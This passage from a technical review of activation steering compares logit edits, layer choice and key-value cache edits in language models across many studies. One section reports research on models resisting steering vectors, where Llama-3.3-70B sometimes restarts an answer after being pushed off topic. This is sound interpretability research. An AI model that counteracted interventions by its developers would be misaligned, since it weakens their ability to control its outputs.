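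| Llama-3.2-3B | 383 | 83.0% | 16.4% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 399 | 92.2% | 7.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 409 | 90.7% | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 426 | 90.6% | 9.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 403 | 89.3% | 9.7% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 369 | 87.0% | 13.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 434 | 47.0% | 50.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 411 | 56.9% | 42.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 401 | 75.1% | 24.4% | 34.4% |
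| Qwen3-8B | 388 | 73.2% | 26.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 377 | 85.4% | 14.3% | 37.1% |

The success rate depends heavily on the target, T. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 32% when T was the lower quartile of the successful answers, 83% at the median and 97% at the upper quartile. The median is a reasonable choice because it gives the right answer its normal level of support, but the 83% reflects that choice as well as the model.

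The experiment shows that for most failures, an ordinary level of support for the right token would have been enough to put it first, even with everything else in the state that favoured the competitor. It does not show that the hidden state is a better place to edit than the logits. Adding slightly more than the missing margin to the right token's logit would put it first in every case, without changing the relative odds of the other tokens.

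These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the first version, the code normalised a final state that common software had already normalised. The top token computed from this doubly normalised state matched the model's own top choice in 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. The first version concluded that the edit almost never works on Qwen2.5-3B. In the revised version, it works in 90.7% of that model's failures, although the prompts and the set of failures also changed.

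### When the competitor stays ahead

The fourth column of the table comes from a calculation that needs only the unedited state. The edit sets the right token's logit to T‖w_a‖, where ‖w_a‖ is the length of its unembedding vector. It also changes the logit of the original competitor b by (T − π)(u_a · w_b). After the edit, the competitor is therefore ahead by:

e = z_b + (T − π)(u_a · w_b) − T‖w_a‖

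In the example, the support of "Paris" is 1. If the target is 2, the logit of "Paris" becomes 4.0, but "Lyon" rises to 2.7 + 1.5 = 4.2, so the excess e is 0.2 and the edit fails. With a target of 2.5, "Paris" reaches 5.0 and "Lyon" 4.95, so the edit works. If the vector for "Lyon" were (2.5, 1), each push towards "Paris" would raise "Lyon" more than "Paris", and no target would be high enough.

No failure with a positive excess recovered in any of the 13 models. A few failures without a positive excess also didn't recover, at most four per model in the first eight and ten in the Qwen3 group, because a third token won or two tokens tied. The predictions are nearly perfect mostly because the formula computes two of the edited logits in advance. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge this and don't present the result as evidence about why the model made the original mistake. The formula still helps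 explain why the smallest Qwen3 models did so badly. In about half of their failures, the edit raised the right token's logit too little to overtake its competitor's.

An edit along the difference between the two unembedding vectors would avoid this problem, because it can always raise the right token's logit above that of a given competitor, as long as the two vectors differ. A third token could still have a higher logit than both.

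A right answer that can be decoded from the middle layers isn't necessarily easy for a final-state edit to put first. When the experimenters paired failures with readable and unreadable answers at similar margins, the edit succeeded less often on the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points. They consider this comparison provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some records. The Qwen3 runs don't have that flaw and show gaps of 8 to 31 points in the same direction, though the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models.

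### From the first token to the full answer

Most answers are longer than one token. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit only at the first decoding step, the right first token appeared about as often as they had calculated, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the same failures in the original eight models. The edit did help. On the Qwen3 models, a control run with the same restriction to tokens containing letters or digits, but without the edit, gave correct answers in only 1.5% to 5.0% of failures.

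The gap arises because the edit acts on the last hidden state, after the model has computed the keys and values it caches for that position. Like any logit edit, it does not change the cache, so the model continues exactly as it would if someone had typed the selected token. Many names share a first token, so selecting that token may not be enough to produce the intended name.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 instruction-tuned models (270 million to 72 billion parameters) the first token of the right answer and let them complete it. On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models. A language model graded the answers, while Ruscio and Thompson matched strings, so the percentages aren't directly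 comparable. In both studies, though, the right first token alone left at least half of the errors in place.

The first token is still the most valuable one to get right. For Llama-3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues found that supplying the correct first token alone fixed more errors than all longer beginnings of the answer combined. Part of the benefit may be that the token hints at the answer, as "P" hints at Paris when the question asks for an Olympic host city. To test this, they gave each of four models both the right first token and a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and was about equally likely beforehand. The models continued the right one with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This suggests the models contain some information about the right answer beyond the hint, though the effect is modest.

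### The edit needs to know the answer

The experimenter has to know the right answer to compute u_a. The experiment therefore tests whether more support for that answer is sufficient, and no one could use it to correct an unknown mistake.

Ruscio and Thompson also tried an edit that doesn't use the answer. They found that the average final state already leans towards the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and that this lean is related to how common a token is in ordinary text. They removed from the final state the direction most closely associated with frequency. This gave the right token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures across the eight models, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for random edits, and it did no better than random on the Qwen3 models. Reducing a general preference for common words doesn't identify which rare word is right.

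Searching the model's own candidates also has limits. Sok and colleagues examined the errors that Llama-3.1 8B made on answers of several tokens. In 57% of them, the right answer didn't begin with any of the top first tokens that together held 95% of the probability. A logit method that edits only within such a set can't produce those answers. They also tried 36 possible first characters and let the model's scores choose among the results. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate, but the search improved accuracy only about as much as beam search, a standard method that extends several partial texts at once, because the model usually scored its own wrong beginning higher.

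### Support from a successful phrasing

A model can answer a question correctly under one phrasing and fail under another, and Ruscio and Thompson used this to look for the source of the missing support. They varied only the instruction line and the format, such as "Question:" or "Q:", and found 18 to 45 cases per model in which the model answered one version correctly but not another.

They then ran the failing version through about three-quarters of the layers, replaced the hidden state at its last position with the one from the successful version, and let the remaining layers finish. The correct first token ranked highest in 56% to 89% of cases. When the replacement came from a different question that the model had answered correctly, the figure was at most 12%. For the Qwen3 models, with 60 pairs each, the corresponding figures were 67% to 90% and at most 23%. So the useful information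 is specific to the fact, and much of it is present in the hidden state well before the last layer.

Replacing only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers worked in 50% to 90% of cases in the original eight models. Replacing only the attention outputs there worked in 24% to 64%, but outputs from a different question sometimes worked almost as well. The last quarter is not the only place that matters, since replacing a band of the same size in the middle of the network worked in 39% to 74% of cases. The experiment shows that an edit at an earlier layer can supply the support, which the later layers then turn into logits, although in this case the experimenters needed a phrasing that already worked. There were too few pairs per model to show where the support first arises.

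## Editing earlier layers, and how the choice of layer matters

An earlier-layer edit also affects the current step's logits only through the final hidden state, but further attention and feed-forward blocks process it on the way. Suppose the edit adds a vector d after some layer. Because the hidden state is a running sum, d stays in it, but the later blocks also take the changed vector as input, and their own outputs may change as a result. By the end of the last layer, the hidden state has changed by:

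total change = d + changes in the outputs of all later blocks

The edit would be equivalent to adding d just before the final normalisation if those outputs stayed the same, but in practice they change. Later blocks can amplify the edit by adding more in the direction of d, partly undo it by adding something in the opposite direction, or redirect it by adding a vector in another direction.

For a small edit, the effect on the logits is approximately:

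z' ≈ z + d J(h) W_U

The matrix J(h) describes how strongly each number in the normalised final state responds to each number in the edited hidden state h. An edit after the final normalisation does not involve J, so the bias is d W_U in every context. For an earlier edit, J depends on h and, through attention, on the rest of the text, so one fixed vector gives a different bias in each context. For example, a politeness vector could raise the logit of "please" in one sentence and "sorry" in another.

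Editing an earlier layer doesn't widen the range of possible logit changes at a single step. The later layers still produce a final state with the same number of dimensions, and a final-state edit could have produced that state directly. But the developer doesn't have to work out the right change for each context, because the later layers compute part of it. An earlier-layer edit also changes the keys and values that the remaining layers store, so it can affect later tokens even when the selected token stays the same.

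### A network small enough to follow by hand

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) built a tiny network in which the best layer to edit depends on the input. It has four tokens, and each hidden state has two numbers. Layer 1 looks up the token's vector. Layer 2 applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network then computes the logits.

A separate function of the logits measures how well the output fits the target behaviour. Each unit of the first number in the layer-2 state raises this score by 2. The second number has a less regular effect. It contributes nothing at 0, lowers the score by 3 anywhere between 4 and 12, contributes nothing again at 16, and raises the score beyond that. Contrastive activation addition gives a steering vector of (1, −6) for layer 1 and (1, 4) for layer 2. The scores are:

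| Token | Layer-1 state | No edit | Edit at layer 1 | Edit at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Tokens 1 and 3 have a negative second number. The layer-1 edit makes it more negative, but ReLU still turns it into zero, so only the helpful change to the first number remains. The layer-2 edit comes after ReLU and raises the second number from 0 to 4, where the score is at its lowest. For tokens 2 and 4, the second number starts at 16. The layer-1 edit reduces it to 10, which lowers the score by 3 points, while the layer-2 edit increases it to 20, which raises the score by 3. For every token, editing the wrong layer gives a lower score than not editing.

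The example depends on that dip in the score, and Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge that it only works with a measure that is not linear in the logits. With these numbers, any linear measure would favour the same layer for all four tokens. The example shows what can happen when the target is a general behaviour, but it is of little use for understanding how to select a particular answer, because the selection margin is linear.

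### How the first methods chose a layer

Three methods from 2023 established this kind of editing. Inference-time intervention (June) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of attention heads. It then edited the heads, across several layers, whose outputs best separated true from false statements. Activation addition (August) took the difference between the hidden states of one positive and one negative example and added it at a single layer. Contrastive activation addition (December) extended this to many pairs.

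The first method had a criterion for where to edit, but the other two mostly left the layer as a setting to tune. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) describes how contrastive activation addition is tuned: the experimenter sweeps through the layers separately for each behaviour, then keeps one setting for every input. The sweep finds a layer that works on average, but it doesn't explain why that layer works.

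### One trained vector per layer

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* compared layers more directly. In each run, the experimenters kept the model's weights fixed and trained a single vector at one layer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. They did this for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because training optimises each vector for its layer, the result estimates how much any fixed vector at that layer could achieve.

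The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Layer edited | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| First | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| Second to last | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |

The best layers were 15 and 16 in Qwen and 9 and 10 in Llama, counting from zero. With sampling, vectors at all layers together reached 42.9% in Qwen and 25.8% in Llama, and a single vector at one of the best layers achieved most of that gain. In Qwen, the last-layer vector did much better with greedy decoding, which suggests that part of the earlier layers' advantage under sampling came from making the model's choices less random. In Llama, the last-layer vector produced almost no gain with greedy decoding.

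The last-layer vector in Qwen mostly affects the opening of the answer. It is added at every token, but it raises probability most for "To" as the first generated word. When the experimenters appended "To" to each prompt and left the model unedited, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points. They report this as about 75% of the vector's gain, which matches their raw scores under greedy decoding, but the scores under sampling imply 70%. In Llama, the corresponding word is "Step", and appending it worked better than the vector under greedy decoding, perhaps because the vector keeps disturbing later tokens where it isn't needed.

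One more layer of processing makes a measurable difference. The experimenters took the vector trained for Qwen's second-to-last layer and added it after the last layer instead, where no block processed it. Its benefit dropped to roughly that of the last-layer vector. When it skipped only the last layer's attention block, it kept over half its gain, so much of the benefit came from the feed-forward block. This vector promoted "To" as well, but it also raised the probability of words that continue a calculation. In one example, it shifted probability from "solution" to "calculations", which may make the model less likely to finish too soon.

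### What later layers do to the vector

The experimenters also followed each edit through the network by subtracting the unedited hidden state from the edited one at every later layer and comparing the difference with the vector trained for that layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Qwen, the change caused by the first-layer vector had a similarity of 0.31 to the next layer's trained vector, but only 0.03 to the vector for layer 20. So an early edit doesn't simply turn into the edit that would have worked at a later layer.

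Two vectors at right angles can still have the same effect on behaviour, so the experimenters trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 and forced them to be at right angles to the originals. Neither matched the original's accuracy, which makes it less likely that the direction is arbitrary.

However, edits at every layer except the last produced average changes to the final hidden state that had a similarity of at least 0.75 to one another. Qwen's later layers therefore turn quite different earlier edits into similar final changes. The last-layer vector makes a different kind of change, with a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

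Some middle and late layers work better than others. Vectors at Qwen's layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% with sampling, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. The experimenters traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, which removed most of the benefit of editing at layer 24. A vector trained for the point just after this step largely closed the gap.

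### Predicting which layer will work

Trying every layer takes time and needs test questions. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, instead score the layers using only the examples from which they compute the steering vector. The method has four steps:

1. Record the hidden states of about 700 pairs of positive and negative examples at each layer.
2. Put every coordinate on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
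3. Subtract the negative state from the positive one in each pair. Each difference is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the hidden state.
4. Find the shortest set of links that connects all the points. The total length of the links is the layer's score, and the method selects the layers with the highest scores.

A high score means that the individual differences vary a lot around their average, which is the steering vector. Older selectors choose layers where the positive and negative examples form well-separated groups, or where the differences all point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these criteria don't measure how far the differences spread out, and they prove that greater variation between examples raises their own score while lowering a common measure of separation.

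Editing a poorly chosen layer can be worse than not editing. On a test of conscientiousness with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, editing early layers had little effect, editing layer 15 helped, and editing some other layers lowered the result below the unedited model's. Without an edit, Qwen2.5-3B gave the wanted answer an average probability of 64.3% across six personality traits. Editing the layer with the best separation lowered this to 61.1%, and editing the three best-separated layers lowered it to 56.4%.

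The evidence that the new score solves the problem is weaker. Across five models and one to three edited layers, the paper reports ten wins, one tie and four losses against LayerNavigator, an older selector. Those numbers match the results for a variant of the method that scales every difference to the same length before scoring. In the paper's table, the main version had seven wins, one tie and seven losses. On Qwen2.5-3B, the variant raised the probability to between 71.8% and 79.7%, while the main version fell below the unedited model when it selected two or three layers. The variant's better results are difficult to reconcile with the paper's argument, because the variant discards the lengths of the individual differences.

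Layer choice also mattered much less for some models. With a single edited layer, all the methods, including random selection, scored within 0.7 points of one another on both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B.

### Choosing a layer for each input

A fixed layer can be a poor choice for many inputs even if it is the best on average. Gadgil and colleagues tested this on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's views and goals. For each question, they added the steering vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and measured the log-probability of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one. The slope of the line through these seven values is the question's "steerability". A positive slope means the vector works in the intended direction.

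Choosing the best layer for each question, rather than using the best fixed layer, raised average steerability by 55% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On average, the best layer for a question was 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. The steerability measure is linear because it is a difference between two logits, so the dip in the constructed example can't explain these results. The many non-linear steps between layers in real models could make the best layer vary.

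These gains are an upper limit, since they require trying every layer and seeing the result. To choose the layer in advance, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best one from the prompt. Compared with the best fixed layer, this raised steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen (12%). The share of questions with a positive slope, meaning that steering pushed the model in the right direction, rose from 75% to 85% in Llama, but only from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

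The method also generally improved steerability on longer answers about truthfulness and safety, although those scores come from comparing supplied good and bad answers. The generated text showed no substantial loss of fluency or coherence when judged by GPT-5.5.

Nelwan and Wicaksono provide further evidence that the best layers differ between inputs. They tested six personality traits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B and searched every set of three layers for each input. As a control, they gave each input the best layers of another input whose answer needed to move in the same direction. The input's own best layers worked better in all 12 combinations of trait and model. Most of the useful layers were in a narrow band around the middle of the model.

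Their search also requires the desired answer, so they trained a predictor to rank the layers from the prompt alone. On inputs that had room to improve, it achieved 93% of the ideal improvement for Llama and 65% for Aya.

### Editing several layers at once

Editing a second or third layer can strengthen the effect, but the extra layers often duplicate what the first edit does. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's models, the steering vectors of the useful middle layers pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. For many inputs, the best set of three layers included one of the three lowest layers, where the edit did almost nothing, so the search was in effect choosing only two layers. When the third layer was also a useful one, editing it raised the probability of the wanted answer by 8.0 points in Llama and 7.3 in Aya.

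Editing too many layers can ruin the text. The experimenters asked for a written explanation of each answer and used GPT-2 Medium to compute the explanation's perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 100 over the unedited model's perplexity as a severe failure. Of the 942 severe failures, 915 came from one case, the trait "desire to create allies" on Llama, with the vectors added at full strength. That case had 30 failures with three edited layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The median rise in perplexity was 810.

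Because the severe failures were concentrated in one combination of trait, model and strength, it is hard to set a general limit on the number of layers to edit. The total size of the edit may matter more than the number of layers, because five similar vectors at full strength add up to a much larger change than one. The experimenters also ran each case with the strength of every vector divided by the square root of the number of layers. Every other combination, including the same trait on Llama at this reduced strength, had at most 17 severe failures.

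Editing a fixed set of layers can make the edit too strong, even where the text stays readable. For one trait on Llama, the average probability of the wanted answer was 81.7% without an edit, 89.2% after editing the layer with the best average effect, and 73.6% after editing the three layers with the best average effects. Nelwan and Wicaksono address this with a rule that adds layers one at a time and stops when another layer brings too little benefit. On Llama, the rule used 2.6 layers on average, and the mean rise in perplexity was 5.6, compared with 9.4 when always using three.

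### Reading the logits and writing to the hidden states

A method can use the logits to work out what needs to change but make the change in the hidden states. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) do this in *CoRect* when a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training. They examined 500 such conflicts with the logit lens. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. In 154 of these, it ranked first in the middle layers and lost its lead in later ones. In the other 128, it ranked first until the very end.

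At each decoding step, CoRect does the following:

1. It runs the model twice, once with the full prompt and once with only the instruction.
2. It applies the logit lens to the last few layers of both runs and finds the tokens whose log-probability rises most when the passage is present.
3. Among these candidates, it favours tokens that occur in the passage and receive attention from the last layer. The winner is the target token t.
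4. It checks the output u of each feed-forward block. If u · w_t is negative, the block is lowering the target's score, and CoRect removes that part of the output:

   u ← u − (u · w_t / ‖w_t‖²) w_t

The first three steps could also supply the bias for a logit edit, so only the fourth makes this a hidden-state method. In the experiments, removing exactly the negative part worked best, and doubling the correction lowered accuracy.

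Ma and colleagues justify the direction w_t by assuming that later layers pass the correction on unchanged, so that J is approximately the identity matrix. If that were exactly true, adding up all the corrections and applying the sum to the final state would have the same effect on the current token. Any advantage of editing earlier layers for that token must therefore come from the changes later layers make to the correction, which the derivation leaves out.

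In the reported results, CoRect had the highest average accuracy on six sets of questions for all four models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it averaged 72.95%, compared with 69.06% for the best logit method. Logit methods scored higher in 4 of the 24 individual comparisons. They also set their biases differently from CoRect, so the results don't separate the effect of finding a better target from the effect of editing a different place.

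In another comparison, the experimenters kept the same target token but forced the model to output it instead of correcting the hidden states. Accuracy was lower on every model. In one example, forcing produced "Ciff Richard", while CoRect produced "Cliff Richard". But forcing a token at every step is the harshest possible logit edit, since it overrides the model even where the target is wrong. Adding a moderate bias to the target token's logit would still let the model choose another token, so it would be a fairer test of whether editing hidden states works better than editing logits.

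### Too early and too late

The common advice to edit near the middle is a compromise. Later layers may weaken an edit made too early or turn it into something else. An edit made too late can do little more than favour certain words, because too few layers remain to adapt it to the context.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* supports the second half of this well, because the same vector had a larger effect when one more layer processed it. The evidence is limited to two models, mathematics problems and fixed vectors. An edit that depends on the current hidden state could adapt to the context without any later layers. "Late" also can't mean the whole last part of the network, since copying in a hidden state from a successful phrasing about three-quarters of the way through still corrected most answers.

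Editing early layers seems to be a problem mainly for vectors that haven't been optimised for their effect on the output. Contrastive vectors did little in the earliest layers of Nguyen and colleagues' Llama example, and almost nothing in the lowest layers Nelwan and Wicaksono tested. Yet a trained vector at the first layer achieved 73% of the all-layer gain in Qwen and 66% in Llama with sampling. Training can adjust a vector to suit what the later layers do with it. A contrastive vector only captures a difference at its own layer, and at the first layer the model may not yet have computed the difference that matters.

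Editing an earlier layer may also give the model more opportunity to correct the edit, because more computation follows it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, where they pushed models off topic by adding vectors for unrelated concepts at every generated token. In 3.8% of responses, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer and did better than on its first attempt. The vectors came from layer 50 of 80, but they added them at layer 33 because this gave "higher-quality results" and made the recoveries easier to interpret.

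The experimenters give no figures comparing layers 33 and 50, and they acknowledge choosing the layer after seeing the outcomes. "Higher-quality results" may not mean better text, since the aim was to study recoveries. In Gemma-2-27B, they likewise chose layer 22 over layer 34 because recoveries were more frequent there, though they were rare at both layers. A further test suggests that much of the correction doesn't depend on later layers detecting the edit. When the experimenters gave the unedited model the beginning of an off-topic answer, reading that text was enough to trigger a restart in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with a restart rate of 2% to 3% for the edited model on the same prompts.

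## How an edit at one token affects later tokens

An edit at one token can affect later tokens through the text and through the cache. Suppose a developer adds a vector to the hidden state at "is" in "The capital of Australia is". If the model then writes "Canberra" instead of "Sydney", the edit acts through the text, because everything that follows continues from "Canberra" even if the developer switches the edit off at once. If the vector is too weak to change the word, the model still writes "Sydney", but the edit can act through the cache. The model has stored different keys and values for "is", and later tokens attend to them, so the rest of the sentence can still change.

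Running the same text through the model with and without the edit isolates the cache route, because the words can't change. To isolate the text route, an experimenter can give the unedited model a text that an edited model wrote, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their test with off-topic answers.

### Which cached entries an edit changes

The attention block in each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden state that the previous layer produced. An edit after layer l therefore changes the token's keys and values in layer l + 1 and, because the changed state passes upwards, in every layer after that. The entries in layers 1 to l stay as they were, since the model computed them before the edit. In a model with L layers, the edit alters L − l layers of that token's cache. With 40 layers, this gives:

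| Where the edit acts | Layers of the token's cache that change | Routes to later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 5 | 35 (layers 6 to 40) | Cache and text |
| After layer 20 | 20 (layers 21 to 40) | Cache and text |
| After layer 39 | 1 (layer 40) | Cache and text |
| After layer 40 | 0 | Text only |
| On the logits | 0 | Text only |

The zero for a final-state edit is hard to reconcile with Sanchez's suggestion that a damaged cache made the adapter's text incoherent.

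A patching experiment shows the same pattern. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained tiny transformers to write a short rationale followed by a claim. Some versions had an extra training objective to make the claim's label predictable from the rationale's hidden states by a simple classifier. They then swapped in different hidden states at the rationale's positions and checked whether the claim changed. Swaps after the first layer changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases for the models with the extra objective and 31% for the model without it. When they swapped the states after the final layer, the claim never followed the swapped states in any version.

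The 0% follows from the architecture, so it mainly confirms that the experimenters set up the test correctly. The gap between 31% and 73% to 89% is more informative. It shows that models which had all learned to write correct claims still differed in how much the claim depended on what they had stored for the rationale. So an edit of the same size at the same layer can have a large effect through the cache in one model and a small effect in another.

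### How much of the edit later tokens pick up

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of values. Suppose, for simplicity, that an edit changes the value at every edited position by the same vector δ and leaves the attention weights alone. The head's output at a later position i then changes by:

change in output_i = S_i δ

S_i is the share of position i's attention that goes to edited positions. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the answer has reached 900 tokens, and attention is spread evenly over all of them, editing one token gives a share of 0.1%. Editing every 25th token of the answer raises the share to 3.6%, and editing every token of the answer raises it to 90%. Skipping tokens, whether at random or by a rule, lowers the share.

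Real attention is very uneven. A later token may give a large weight to one earlier word and almost no weight to the next hundred, so a single edit can have a large effect if it falls on a heavily weighted word. Edits also change the keys, which can increase or decrease the attention that the edited positions receive.

When all the edits act at one layer l, they can't build on one another without limit through the cache alone. A later token's hidden state after layer l depends only on layers 1 to l, and earlier edits don't change the cached entries in those layers. For a given text, each new edit therefore acts on the same hidden state as it would without the earlier edits. Earlier edits affect later tokens only above layer l, where at most L − l layers can pass the effects along.

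The effects of edits can build up indefinitely only through the generated text. A word that an edit helped to select becomes input to the model and passes through every layer, including those below the edit. This can change the state that the next edit acts on, which can change the next word, and so on. Editing several layers at once is a partial exception, because the edits at higher layers act on states that the lower edits have changed, even when the text is fixed.

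### One edit or many in a recurrent network

The LSTM, an older type of network, doesn't have this limit. It has no cache, and each layer passes its hidden state to the same layer at the next step, so an edit to that state carries over to the layer where it was made. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) used an LSTM to compare a single edit with edits at every step in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*.

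They looked for a few units, meaning single numbers in the hidden state, that control one grammatical choice. In one task, the edit had to turn a singular verb into a plural one or the reverse. In the other, it had to change the pronoun for a person with a given profession. The single edit set the chosen units once, at the subject of the sentence. The repeated edit set them at every word before the target. A measure called KL divergence recorded how far each edit shifted the model's other predictions, where 0 means no shift:

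| Task | Edit | Choice reversed | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | Once | 88.8% | 0.032 |
| Verb number | Every step | 99.3% | 0.075 |
| Pronoun | Once | 95.8% | 0.009 |
| Pronoun | Every step | 100% | 0.075 |

Editing at every step was more reliable than a single edit but disturbed the other predictions more. These results come from training that penalised this disturbance. Without the penalty, the divergence on verb number was 0.034 for a single edit and 0.208 for editing at every step.

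The single edit changed only about five of the network's 1,300 units and still usually worked. De Cao and colleagues suggest that these units start a memory that the network then keeps in other units. The repeated edit also covers the word right before the verb, whose hidden state predicts the verb directly, and this may account for part of its higher success rate.

### Editing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) argue in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that editing hidden states at every decoding step is unstable because each edit passes through all the higher layers and also affects future tokens, which receive edits of their own. Small changes can then compound until the text deteriorates. They propose editing the key-value cache once, before generation starts.

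Their aim was to make small models reason step by step before answering. The method works as follows:

1. Build pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples and end with the same question. In one prompt the examples include reasoning steps, written by GPT-4o, and in the other they give only the answers.
2. Run both prompts and record the keys and values at the last token in every layer.
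3. Average the differences over all pairs. This gives one key vector, S_K, and one value vector, S_V, for each layer.
4. For a new question, run prefill as usual. Then change the stored entries at the last token of the prompt template, in every layer:

   K ← K + c_K S_K

   V ← V + c_V S_V

5. Generate the answer with no further edits.

By the end of prefill, the model has already computed the logits for the first word of the answer, so editing the cache at that point cannot affect that word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The model processes this token after the edit, so it attends to the changed cache entries when it predicts the first word.

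They tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. For comparison, they also added a contrastive steering vector at one middle layer for every generated token, and they tried a prompt that ends with "Let's think step by step". The table gives the average change in accuracy over the six models with greedy decoding, in percentage points, calculated from their results:

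| Questions | Step-by-step prompt | Vector at every generated token | Cache edited once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | +1.1 | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | +2.3 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| All | +1.4 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Editing the cache once did better than editing hidden states at every token in 19 of 24 combinations of model and test, though the average gap was only about one point. The prompt did about as well as the cache edit and requires no access to the model's internals. When outputs were sampled, the cache edit slightly lowered arithmetic accuracy in five of the six models. The cache edit did better on Llama-3.1-70B, where it raised accuracy on a subset of the MATH test from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%.

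The edit changes how the models write. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from an average of 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 for the step-by-step prompt. This whole effect starts in the cache, because the method never edits the logits or the current hidden state. Changing a single token's cached entries can therefore affect an entire answer, at least when the change covers every layer.

These results don't show that repeated edits accumulate. Belitsky and colleagues present accumulation as the "core intuition" behind their method but don't measure it. Their two methods also differ in more than the number of edits. One changes keys and values in all layers at a prompt token, and the other changes the hidden state at one layer for generated tokens. To test the effect of repetition, they would have had to compare making an edit once with making the same edit at every step.

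A single edit to the key-value cache also affects later tokens. Changing a token's stored entries in layer 5 leaves its entries in layer 6 untouched, which is the stability that Belitsky and colleagues describe. But the next token attends to the changed entries, which changes its own hidden states and the keys and values that the model computes from them and stores. Later tokens attend to those entries in turn, so the effect spreads without further edits.

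An edit at one token can also be too strong. In a test of reasoning styles on a 360-million-parameter model, one vector was meant to produce a strategy followed by a solution, but about half of the answers repeated the label "Strategy:" in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues attribute this to excessive strength, which they hadn't tuned for each style. In a test of Llama-3.2-1B on science questions, accuracy was 53.7% without an edit, peaked at 55.0% with a value strength of 6, and fell below 52% at strengths above 8.

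### Measuring the cache route on a fixed text

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the cache route directly. The project aimed to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts a solution to check its work in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "But". Vitenko built a steering vector that makes the model continue with the solution instead, and added it at layer 20 of 28, only at paragraph breaks. The edit is strong because the added vector has the same norm as the hidden state.

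In the cache test, Vitenko took 789 answers that the model had written with the edit, 1.93 million tokens in total, and ran each one through the model twice. The tokens were the same both times, but the edit was active only once. Comparing the probability of each token in the two runs gave these results:

- About 1% of tokens came right after an edited paragraph break. The median ratio between their two probabilities was 793, so the edit made a typical one of them hundreds of times more likely.
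- The edit could affect all the other tokens only through the cache. Their median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 of the 1.9 million ratios were above 10.

A token with a probability of 50% in one run would almost always have a probability between 40% and 60% in the other. The exceptions make up 0.9% of tokens, or about 22 in an average answer of 2,400. That is enough to change a few words, but it doesn't suggest that the context was badly damaged.

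Nevertheless, on the full GSM8K test, a version of the edit that skipped the first 255 generated tokens shortened answers by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Most of this effect presumably comes from how the changed words affect later ones. The edit makes "Therefore" more likely than "Wait" at the start of a paragraph, and the model then continues from "Therefore" as it normally would.

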